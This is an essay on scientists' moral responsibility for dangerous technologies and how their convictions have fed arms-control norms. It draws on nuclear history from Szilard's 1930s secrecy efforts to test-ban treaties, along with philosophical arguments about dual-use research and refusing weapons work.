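# Scientists' responsibility for dangerous technologies and the making of arms-control norms

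## Background: responsibility, norms and arms control

Scientists' responsibility for dangerous technologies is the idea that people who discover or build something that could kill on a vast scale have a duty to try to prevent it from doing so. The idea became a public cause in 1945, when physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb began to campaign for limits on it. Biologists have since made similar arguments about engineered organisms. Computer scientists have made them about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated, and about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

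Sometimes a norm among states has followed. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, here mostly states or scientists, and it need not be written into law. The strongest norms are taboos, which actors would hardly consider breaking, whatever the advantage.

The physicist Frank von Hippel (2025), writing as a participant in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, lists examples of a few scientists' convictions becoming rules between states: the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, the treaty limiting missile defences of 1972, the American-Soviet missile treaties of 1987 and 1991, and the comprehensive test ban of 1996. Generals, finance ministers and voters also had reasons to want several of these agreements, and von Hippel himself thinks politicians are more likely to listen when the public is engaged. Scientists' support for a treaty that was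 later agreed is therefore not enough to show that they caused it.

### Responsibility and dual-use research

Responsibility has several meanings, and arguments about scientists often shift between them. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, the chemists whose experiments in Berlin in December 1938 revealed that uranium nuclei can split, bear causal responsibility for the atomic bomb in the limited sense that their work is part of its history. They are to blame for it only if they also knew or should have known what would follow, and could reasonably have acted otherwise. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or reduce future harm, and a person can have it without having caused anything. A chemist who has never worked on weapons, but who recognises that a list of purchases fits a nerve-agent programme, plausibly has such a duty because she can see what others cannot. Finally, some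 duties belong to a role. A government adviser owes the minister candour and the head of a laboratory owes colleagues a safe building, and these duties mostly end when the person leaves the post.

Scientists' share of the forward-looking duty is debatable. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, stresses that responsibility for extreme risks lies with many actors, including governments, funders, universities, companies, professional bodies and individual researchers. The scientists' share is harder to determine for dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, research on how a virus spreads between mammals may help someone design a vaccine or make a more dangerous virus. Researchers often cannot tell at the outset which use will matter more.

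### Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation

Most of the rules in this report are forms of arms control, meaning agreed limits on the development, testing, possession or use of weapons. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, defines the term more broadly, as any agreement among states to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential. Arms control can be tacit, and a state can begin it alone. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. Arms control need not do either, and may even allow more of some weapon if the increase makes a crisis less likely to end in war. Non-proliferation aims to keep a weapon from states or groups that do not yet have it, and does not by itself disarm those that do.

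These differences caused quarrels. In the early 1960s the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it, and to limit its scope and violence if it came. Larsen reports that many supporters of disarmament regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause. Scientists could therefore disagree over whether a treaty was a success or a way of making the bomb permanent.

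Larsen explains why states agree to arms limits by starting from the security dilemma. Each side assumes the worst about the other's weapons and arms in reply, which can leave both less safe. An agreement can interrupt this if each side has reason to think the other will keep it. Agreements therefore depend on verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply, and governments could hardly do without technical experts on this subject.

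States also negotiate arms control for less cooperative reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 article, distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: disarmament, stability (limiting weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage (limiting a rival more than oneself). Between the world wars, for instance, the United States and Britain imposed on Japan a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength, in their own favor. States bargaining for advantage need good negotiators and good intelligence, but they do not particularly need scientists motivated by conscience.

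### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have described two ways in which ideas might nevertheless move a state: through what its officials believe to be true, and through what they believe to be proper. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, dealt with beliefs about what is true. His subject was the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

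- principled beliefs, which give them a moral reason to act;
- causal beliefs about how a problem arises and what different policies would do about it;
- notions of validity, that is, criteria for judging what counts as knowledge in their field;
- a policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at the problem, presumably in the belief that human welfare will gain.

An epistemic community combines shared knowledge with a shared policy aim. Physicists as a profession share methods and knowledge but no view of what a government ought to do with them, while members of an interest group share an aim but may disagree about causes. Haas adds a demanding test. If evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would not.

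Experts can gain influence when officials face a problem they do not understand, such as how to avert nuclear war or what threatens the ozone layer. Experts explain the causes and consequences, and officials may use that explanation to work out where their country's interest lies. The influence lasts if the experts, or people who think like them, take posts in ministries and international secretariats. Conferences, journals and joint research can then spread the same ideas to other countries. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) applied the concept to the American thinkers who developed nuclear arms control.

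Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states still limits what experts can achieve, and that their consensus can be influential without being true.

### The life of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm, a shared belief about what is proper, into three stages. In the first, emergence, people or groups called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states to adopt a new standard of behaviour. They need an organisation to work from and, usually, a new way of describing the issue. For example, Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker changed by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

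Many norms never get past the first stage. If enough states agree, a norm cascade follows, in which states adopt the norm quickly because many others already have. Their motives include legitimacy, conformity and their leaders' wish to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, compliance becomes almost automatic and people stop debating the norm.

Finnemore and Sikkink read the evidence as showing that a norm rarely tips from emergence into cascade before about a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took about eighty years to reach twenty states, in 1930, and then spread to about forty-eight more in the next twenty years. By May 1997 about sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

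The claim depends on which states adopt the norm as well as how many. Critical states are chiefly those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, so a country that makes mines matters more to a mine ban than one that never had any. Not every critical state has to join, and the mine ban spread without the United States. But numbers alone may achieve little. More than seventy states, over a third of the world's total, have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons since 2017, and none of them has nuclear weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses tentative and acknowledge that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and could not predict when one would.

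Scientists can figure in both accounts, but the evidence for each would differ. Experts' influence should appear in briefing papers, appointments and revised official estimates, while norm entrepreneurs' influence should appear in the reasons that governments feel obliged to give. When American officials explained at length why they had to keep land mines in Korea, they showed that they recognised a norm against mines, since otherwise they would have had nothing to explain. Professions can also instil their own norms through training, so scientists may have a rule where states have none.

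### From conviction to rule, and the rival explanations

Several steps separate a scientist's private conviction from an arms-control rule, and something other than scientists' sense of responsibility might explain the outcome of each step.

Scientists' involvement in arms control begins with moral argument, when a scientist concludes that she is partly responsible for how her work is used. She may reach that view early and act on it, or adopt it later to make peace with what she has done. Somebody then has to recognise a danger before it is obvious. Scientists are often well placed to do this, but a war ministry watching an enemy's laboratories may notice the same danger and decide to build the weapon first. Scientists also have to hold to their convictions despite secrecy, dependence on a salary, and pressure from employers and colleagues. When people leave a weapons project and it shrinks,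 the cause of both may be a budget cut rather than conviction.

Some scientists gain access to government, though Haas himself acknowledges that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want and to have someone to share the blame if it fails. Others take part in unofficial, or track-two, diplomacy, in which citizens of rival states meet without negotiating for their governments. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists together across the Cold War divide and beyond it since 1957. Governments also influenced the scientists. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes the Chinese government's political control of its delegation and how the US State Department, in the early 1960s, barred members of an official advisory board from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through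 Pugwash. Two governments that both fear nuclear war also have a reason to cooperate without scientists bringing them together.

Scientists can bypass officials and present evidence of harm directly to the public. However, the public may respond instead to a focusing event (a sudden, visible event, such as an accident or near miss, that puts a danger on the political agenda), and a government may act because of the next election. Whether societies can act without a disaster depends on further conditions. When a weapon is prohibited, the armed forces may already have had little use for it. In Larsen's account, the United States gave up chemical and biological weapons because it judged that keeping them would not make it safer, even if other countries kept theirs.

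Researchers can also restrain themselves through a moratorium, a voluntary or imposed temporary halt to a kind of research or activity. In 1974 molecular biologists called on colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on guidelines. Sundaram asks whether they were mainly trying to forestall stricter regulation from outside.

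### Why influence is hard to prove

Haas sets out how to show that a community influenced decision makers. The investigator identifies the community's members, establishes what they believed, traces what they did and shows how it affected decision makers at particular moments. The investigator also identifies the credible outcomes that this influence ruled out and considers other explanations for what the decision makers did. Haas also wants comparisons with countries and organisations where no such community was active.

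Statistics offer little help with this history because there have been only a few dozen major arms agreements since 1899, and many of them involve the same governments. Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most research on epistemic communities has looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Choosing a case because it ended in a treaty also leaves out the cases in which scientists campaigned just as hard and nothing happened.

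Much of the testimony comes from participants. In the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, the historian Lodovica Clavarino points out that Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders of Pugwash, wrote many of the works on it. Participants know things that no archive holds, but they know their own conversations with officials far better than what else those officials were hearing.

The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits "the efforts of a few scientists" for the ratification of a US-Soviet treaty limiting nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In 1988, before the treaty was ratified, American and Soviet teams jointly measured the yield of a nuclear test in each country and showed that seismic instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. The experiment removed a technical objection, but it went ahead because both governments agreed to it, and by then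 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already shown that he wanted to stop testing. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser, and Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985. Velikhov may have persuaded him, but the order of events is also consistent with Gorbachev favouring a physicist whose advice he already wanted to hear.

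It may not be possible to separate technical advice cleanly from political advice. Physics Today's *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* treats science and politics as inseparable in nuclear arms control, and a scientist who tells a president that a test ban is verifiable gives both kinds of advice at once.

The main difficulty in judging scientists' influence on arms control is that nobody can observe the same decades without them. Historians can partly make up for this by asking whether officials changed position after meeting an argument that was new to them, whether papers from the time record this, and whether similar governments without such advisers behaved differently. The answers will usually support a weaker claim than "scientists caused the treaty". Scientists may have hastened an agreement, altered its terms, or given leaders respectable reasons for a choice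 those leaders had made on other grounds.

### Dates

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Hague Declarations on asphyxiating gases, expanding bullets and projectiles dropped from balloons |
| 1925 | Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war |
| 1945 | First nuclear test; atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1954 | American "Bravo" hydrogen-bomb test at Bikini Atoll |
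| 1955 | Russell–Einstein Manifesto |
| 1957 | First Pugwash Conference |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty; Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature |
| 1975 | Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty |
| 1991 | START I, on American and Soviet strategic weapons |
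| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention opens for signature |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opens for signature |
| 1997 | Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines |
| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons; Asilomar conference on AI |
| 2026 | Expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons |

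## Are scientists responsible for what others do with their work?

People who deny that scientists are responsible for what others do with their work are often rejecting blame, while people who affirm it often mean that scientists have a duty to prevent harm. Both may be right about the same scientist. But some arguments against responsibility would also free scientists of that duty, and several of these came from physicists who had just helped build the atomic bomb.

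### Arguments against special responsibility

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, had consulted for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. In October 1945 he told a lecture audience that responsibility for the weapon fell on the government and the people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). In his essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947), he defended the freedom to investigate anything, because in taking up the challenge of understanding nature "man can dare to accept no handicaps". In 1948 he told *Time*, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." Jalloh (2024) quotes both the essay and this remark in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*.

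The joke contains an argument that knowledge is neutral. Facts about uranium are indeed the same whoever finds them, and they don't determine how they should be used. But people are responsible for what they do, and that includes looking for a fact, publishing it and building a device. J. Robert Oppenheimer, once Bridgman's student, ran into this difficulty in November 1945, when he spoke to the scientists of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, soon after resigning as its director. In the speech, printed as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he said that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity": a scientist believes that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the power to control it. Yet he had said earlier that the bomb involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he did not feel any of them had learned very much from it in a deep sense.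 If so, the value of knowledge justifies the physics of the 1930s far better than it justifies Los Alamos.

The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) Jalloh is answering, finds two arguments in Bridgman. The stronger one is that discovery outweighs every other value, which hardly anyone would accept. The weaker one is that science is very valuable and could not work properly if scientists had to answer for its results. Douglas replies that scientists already bear some of this responsibility. Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and it would have been absurd to call that somebody else's responsibility. Her example refutes a complete exemption, but it is less effective against Bridgman's main concern, because the danger came from the experimenters' own act and not from what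 someone else might later do with the result.

Jalloh defends a narrower version of Bridgman's view, in which science is an individual's commitment to finding things out and only values that arise from that commitment belong inside it. This is plausible as a rule for judging evidence, because a physicist should not let her politics decide whether a measurement is correct. But it does not tell her whether to take a job in a weapons laboratory, which she has to decide using all her values, not only her scientific ones. Oppenheimer ended his speech on much the same point, saying that "we are not only scientists; we are men, too."

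A different argument is that the bomb raised moral questions but scientists were not the people to settle them. Edward Teller, later the chief promoter of the American hydrogen bomb, made this argument to the physicist Leo Szilard in early July 1945, when Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that it was an accident that the scientists had worked out "this dreadful thing", and that this gave them no special voice in how it was used. The decision had to pass to the people as a whole, he argued, and the scientists' one duty was to help end the secrecy so that the people would know what they were deciding.

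Teller was right that inventing a weapon does not confer authority over it. A few hundred unelected physicists had no mandate to decide how to end a war. But the public could not decide either in July 1945, because it did not know the bomb existed, and Teller was content to wait until the military situation allowed openness. Meanwhile, he took a side himself by suggesting that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince everybody that the next war would be fatal.

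Teller later changed his mind. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, quotes memoirs in which Teller decided that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility and Oppenheimer right that they knew too little about politics. Teller now thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the details to President Truman. Wellerstein notes that Teller sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, so his recollections are poor evidence of what he believed in 1945. Still, the suggestion is a good answer to his own letter, because people with no mandate to decide can offer another option to those who have one.

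It also matters who first proposed the weapons. In *Misuse of Science* (2000), a draft paper for a Pugwash conference, Atiyah, Benjamin and colleagues point out that governments did not know enough to start nuclear weapons programmes unaided and that scientists "had to inform and prod them into action". A scientist who has lobbied for a weapon can hardly argue afterwards that such choices belong to governments. This applies only to a few well-connected people, not to the thousands whom the programmes later hired.

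In a 1947 lecture, published as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), Oppenheimer argued that scientists cannot hope to evaluate what their research will do for other people, except that it will produce knowledge if it is sound. He said that taking responsibility for the results had achieved little and would achieve little in future, and that at worst it gave scientists an excuse to meddle in fields they had not troubled to learn. The same lecture contains his famous remark that "the physicists have known sin". The two claims are compatible, since a person can feel guilty about something and doubt that the feeling will help anyone.

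Being unable to foresee harm is a good defence for someone doing basic research with no known application. The defence gets weaker as the work approaches a use, and a warhead designer cannot rely on it at all. Douglas holds scientists to the ordinary standards of recklessness and negligence, which do not require them to predict the future. Scientists are reckless if they knowingly impose an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a competent colleague would have noticed. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that science academies in more than sixty countries endorsed a similar standard in 2005, under which scientists should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of what they do. One weakness is that the standard depends on what colleagues normally think about, so if nobody in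 a field discusses misuse, failing to foresee it will look reasonable.

*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* argues that a scientist who seems to face a dual-use problem must deal with it somehow, though she need not forecast correctly how her work will be used. She can assess the likely uses of the knowledge and decide whether to continue, or she can change the situation, for example by first developing a way to prevent the misuse. "Scientific isolationism" is the view that she need do neither. One might defend this view by comparing her with a barrister, who need not decide whether a client is guilty because a court will. The comparison holds only if a regulator has both the job of assessing misuse and the information to do it. Without such a regulator, nobody will assess misuse unless the scientist does.

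### Arguments for special responsibility

The simplest argument for holding scientists responsible is that they helped to cause the danger. Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah: "If you create something, you should be concerned with the consequences," whether it is a discovery or a child. Rotblat (1999), in *The social conscience of scientists*, adds that the old defence of pure science assumed that discovery and application were decades apart and done by different people. He thinks this separation has largely gone.

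Atiyah's comparison supports less than he wants. Parents are responsible for what a small child does, but much less for what a grown son freely chooses to do, and a government that drops a bomb has also chosen freely. The causal contribution is also spread across very many people. Rovelli (2026) reports in *The responsibility of scientists* that the Manhattan Project directly employed more than 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Rovelli, a theoretical physicist, also writes that scientists carry moral weight "as the creators of the nuclear monster". Physicists born after 1945 did not create it, and belonging to the same profession does not make them guilty, so any duty they have must come from something else.

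The causal argument is much stronger when the purpose of the work is to cause harm. John Forge, a contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), has argued at book length against weapons research. In his view, people who design weapons give others the means to do harm, and are responsible for what they could foresee as well as what they intended. A design also outlasts the war that prompted it, so a designer with a just cause cannot know who will use it next. If the later uses of a weapon are unpredictable, that is a reason not to design it, which reverses Oppenheimer's point about foresight. The argument is hardest to accept for someone who faces an aggressor now and has no other means of defence.

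Medical researchers have duties to the people they experiment on. In *On Genies and Bottles*, David Koepsell (2010) would extend such duties to humanity as a whole when research could lead to a catastrophe, whether or not anyone intended it. This is reasonable when the research itself is dangerous, because everyone is then exposed to the danger without having consented. Misuse by a third party is less like a medical experiment, and Koepsell still needs to explain how far one person is responsible for what another does.

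Scientists' special knowledge is a firmer basis for responsibility than their part in causing the danger. Atiyah's other reasons include that scientists understand the technical problems better, can help solve them and can warn of dangers that discoveries may bring. These reasons apply even to scientists who have done nothing wrong, but they cover only matters on which scientists have special knowledge. Rovelli says that scientists should warn about nuclear war partly because they have the tools to evaluate the risk, and then argues that Russia could not threaten London, Paris or Berlin. He may be right, but being a physicist gives him no particular authority on Russian military strength.

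Some people argue that scientists trained and paid with public money owe the public something in return. Candour, at least, seems a fair return, but the argument cannot easily support a duty to refuse weapons work, because the same public may be paying for the weapon through its elected government. Atiyah also gave a prudential reason for scientists to take responsibility, which is that the public blames them for nuclear weapons and can cut their budgets or regulate them. This gives scientists a motive to look responsible, which they might do without being responsible.

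Finally, scientists can withhold their labour. In 1995 Hans Bethe, who had directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called on scientists in all countries to stop developing and making nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. He said individuals could still influence events "by withholding their skills". Whether a scientist's refusal does influence events depends on what happens afterwards.

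### "If I don't, someone else will"

Refusing weapons work can make a difference even when someone else will probably do it, although scientists who take such work often say otherwise. In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory asks a specialist to help design a weapon. If she refuses, there is an 80% chance that the laboratory finds an equally able replacement after three months, and a 20% chance that it finds nobody as good and finishes eighteen months late. Her refusal therefore delays the weapon by six months on average (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 18).

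Suppose that in each month of the weapon's existence there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody uses it and kills 100,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths a month. Suppose also that a treaty will abolish the weapon on a fixed date about ten years away. Her refusal has three effects:

| Effect of refusing | Invented assumption | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Six fewer months of danger, at 100 deaths a month | +600 |
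| Loss of influence from inside | She had a 10% chance of winning a safety lock that would avert 5,000 deaths; her replacement has a 4% chance | −300 |
| Signal to colleagues | A 5% chance that enough others leave to delay the weapon by another 20 months | +100 |
| Total | | +400 |

On these numbers she should refuse, although the laboratory will almost certainly build the weapon. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If her chance of winning the safety lock were 20%, her lost influence would lead to 800 expected deaths, and it would be better for her to stay. Without the fixed end date, a delay might only postpone the same danger. Delay is most useful when other events are under way, such as a negotiation or the last months of a war.

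Loss of influence is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because someone who wants to keep an interesting job has good reason to overestimate it. Resigning may also fail to send the intended signal. Rotblat left Los Alamos before the bomb was finished and the project continued, and a quiet resignation tells colleagues very little. If only the most scrupulous people leave, the laboratory may become less careful.

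All of this assumes that the weapon does more harm than good. Atiyah and colleagues acknowledge that some scientists thought it was their duty to work on nuclear weapons, first against Hitler and then in the Cold War. A scientist who believes that the weapon will prevent a war would count the 600 as a benefit instead of a harm. She and the person who refuses disagree about deterrence, and working out who would replace whom will not settle that disagreement.

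Even if another scientist would immediately step in and do identical work, this would not show that the work was permissible. A hired killer can say, perhaps truthfully, that his client would otherwise have hired someone else. Most people don't think this excuses him, because they believe that taking part in a serious wrong matters in itself, whether or not it changes the outcome. A strict consequentialist will disagree, but she still has to weigh all the consequences of doing the work, and whether someone else would do it is only one consideration.

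### Individual and joint responsibility

Scientists acting separately may produce an outcome that nearly all of them wanted to avoid. Like their governments, the physicists of two rival countries can face a security dilemma, and both groups may then build a weapon that they would all prefer neither country had. If each group would hold back provided the other did, they need only a way to assure each other of this, but if one would build the weapon regardless, they also need enforcement.

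Atiyah and colleagues mention the argument that physicists everywhere could have agreed early on not to urge their governments to pursue a fission bomb. In his farewell speech, Oppenheimer listed several motives for building it, including the fear that the enemy would get it first. According to Rovelli, Germany had nothing comparable to the Manhattan Project. Restraint might therefore have been safe, but the physicists in America could not have known this.

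In *The Physicists* (1962), a play by the Swiss writer Friedrich Dürrenmatt, a physicist hides in an asylum to keep his discoveries from the world, but the asylum's director copies them. Dürrenmatt appended twenty-one points to the play. *Scientists, Engineers, and the Challenges of Technologies That Impact Everyone* (Glaser, 2025) reproduces points 16 to 18, in which Dürrenmatt writes that the content of physics concerns physicists but its impact concerns everyone, that what concerns everyone can be resolved only by everyone, and that any individual's attempt to resolve it alone must fail.

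The last point is convincing as a claim that individuals cannot resolve the problem, but it is too pessimistic if it means that they can do nothing useful. By refusing, the specialist in the example reduces the expected number of deaths, even though she does not resolve the problem. Point 17 also counts against a private pact among physicists. If they had secretly agreed to keep a weapon from an elected government at war, a small group would have been deciding for everyone. Teller raised a smaller version of this objection against Szilard.

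Seumas Miller, a philosopher who writes on collective-action problems in the Rappert and Selgelid volume, treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility. Each scientist is responsible for the outcome together with the others, because it depends on what all of them do. The responsibility does not belong to an entity called "science" over and above its members. If it takes four people to lift a beam off an injured man, none of them can be blamed for failing to lift it alone, but any of them can be blamed for walking away while the other three are ready, or for not calling for help when nobody else has noticed. The analogy is weaker for tens of thousands of scientists in rival countries, because nobody can see who else is ready to act and each person's share is small enough to ignore.

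A scientist may have no duty to make a sacrifice that achieves nothing by itself, but she still has duties that do not depend on others acting too. The clearest is the duty to warn, since one person with good evidence may be enough. She also has a duty to make her warning accurate. Oppenheimer told his colleagues at Los Alamos to separate scrupulously what they knew to be true from what they hoped might be true, partly because officials' questions often made it hard to give an answer that did not mislead.

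Organising helps people who are willing to act but don't know who else is. A scientist might, for instance, promise to refuse certain work once a thousand others have made the same promise. She gives up very little until enough colleagues have joined for the refusal to have an effect.

Common rules go further, because they also bind the person who would have taken the job. Rotblat proposed that national academies set up ethics committees to examine the potentially harmful long-term effects of research projects, using criteria agreed internationally. If this worked, a project rejected in one country would not move to another. Bridgman would have regarded such committees as a threat to science. Another objection is democratic. Rotblat wanted eminent scientists to sit on the committees and thought it "far better" that scientists should exercise any control themselves, but the public may reasonably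 ask why a profession should judge the risks of its own work.

These duties do not fall equally on everyone. A senior physicist whom ministers consult can warn them informally, but a doctoral student whose supervisor controls her funding may risk her career by raising the same concern in a seminar. It seems unfair to expect as much of her.

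## The atomic scientists before Hiroshima, 1933–1945

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of scientists foreseeing a weapon and trying to control it. Between 1933 and 1945 a small group of physicists, several of them refugees from Hitler, tried to keep the idea secret, then urged the American government to pursue it, and finally tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. Leo Szilard took part in nearly all of these efforts, although he never held a post with decision-making authority.

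### Szilard's chain reaction and the secret patent

Szilard, a Hungarian who had worked in Berlin, moved to London in 1933 after Hitler took power. That September he read that Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". As Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was waiting at traffic lights near Russell Square when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike two more nuclei and produce four. Eighty doublings would produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

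Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, or whether any would. The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses this in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, which Katja Grace conducted in 2014 for a study of Szilard. Nobody had yet discovered fission, some of the reactions in Szilard's patent would have released no energy, and no experiment supported any of them. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". The British physicists who ignored him in the mid-1930s therefore had no good way to tell his warning from the many speculative ideas that come to nothing.

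Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty so that it could stay secret. His purpose is uncertain. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, treats the patent as an attempt to control what others did with the idea, while Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted to get military experts to examine it. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military, according to *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of the study it commissioned from Grace.

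In 1935 Szilard proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results among themselves without publishing them. He predicted that people would think it premature to act until it was too late. Weart reports that Szilard's colleagues found scientific secrecy alien and suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

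### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A bomb would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, and nobody had yet measured how many it released. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought the cautious course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions.

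On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. He explained that the research might lead to bombs and that he might later send a cable proposing to withhold results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but he did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French team assumed that Szilard had given up, and it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

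The Columbia physicists had by then found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within days Szilard and Edward Teller argued for delaying publication. Fermi considered publishing basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission released, was still unpublished.

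His friends tried to turn the idea into an agreement between laboratories. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, cabled the terms to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. The main thing the scheme still needed was French consent.

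Joliot-Curie refused. Weart gives several reasons, drawn partly from the later recollections of Joliot-Curie's colleagues. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle. His team also expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for developing it. They strongly doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Even if everyone did, copies of papers circulating privately in four countries would probably reach Germany.

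The French acted partly out of self-interest, but holding back would have made sense only if others did the same, and Fermi's letter had given them reason to think he would not. Weart suggests they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

In April the French published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed. According to MIRI's summary, the French publication caused several powers to begin weapons programmes, but this probably overstates its effect. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer knew of fission, they each saw the possibility of a chain reaction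 within about a week of one another. A successful pact might have delayed the German project, but German physicists could have made the same measurement.

### Self-censorship in 1940 and its effect on Germany

American physicists began to withhold important results in 1940, including two that might have helped Germany. One concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. Fermi found that graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and turned to heavy water, which they had to get from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

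Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced this reliance on heavy water. But he notes that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans do not appear to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have attracted more attention, but it might not have corrected the mistake.

The other result concerned plutonium. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilard whether to publish a paper on getting explosive energy from the common form of uranium. Szilard saw that the new element Turner described would be much easier to purify for a bomb than the rare isotope uranium-235, and Turner agreed to wait. German physicists worked out the same idea in July, so his silence delayed them by at most a couple of months. Soviet physicists learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Secrecy about plutonium may therefore have delayed the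 Soviet Union, a future ally, more than Germany, the intended target.

Grace concluded that Szilard's secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. She added that this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Her assessment seems right and is a fair defence of Szilard, who could not have known in 1940 how poorly the German project would do.

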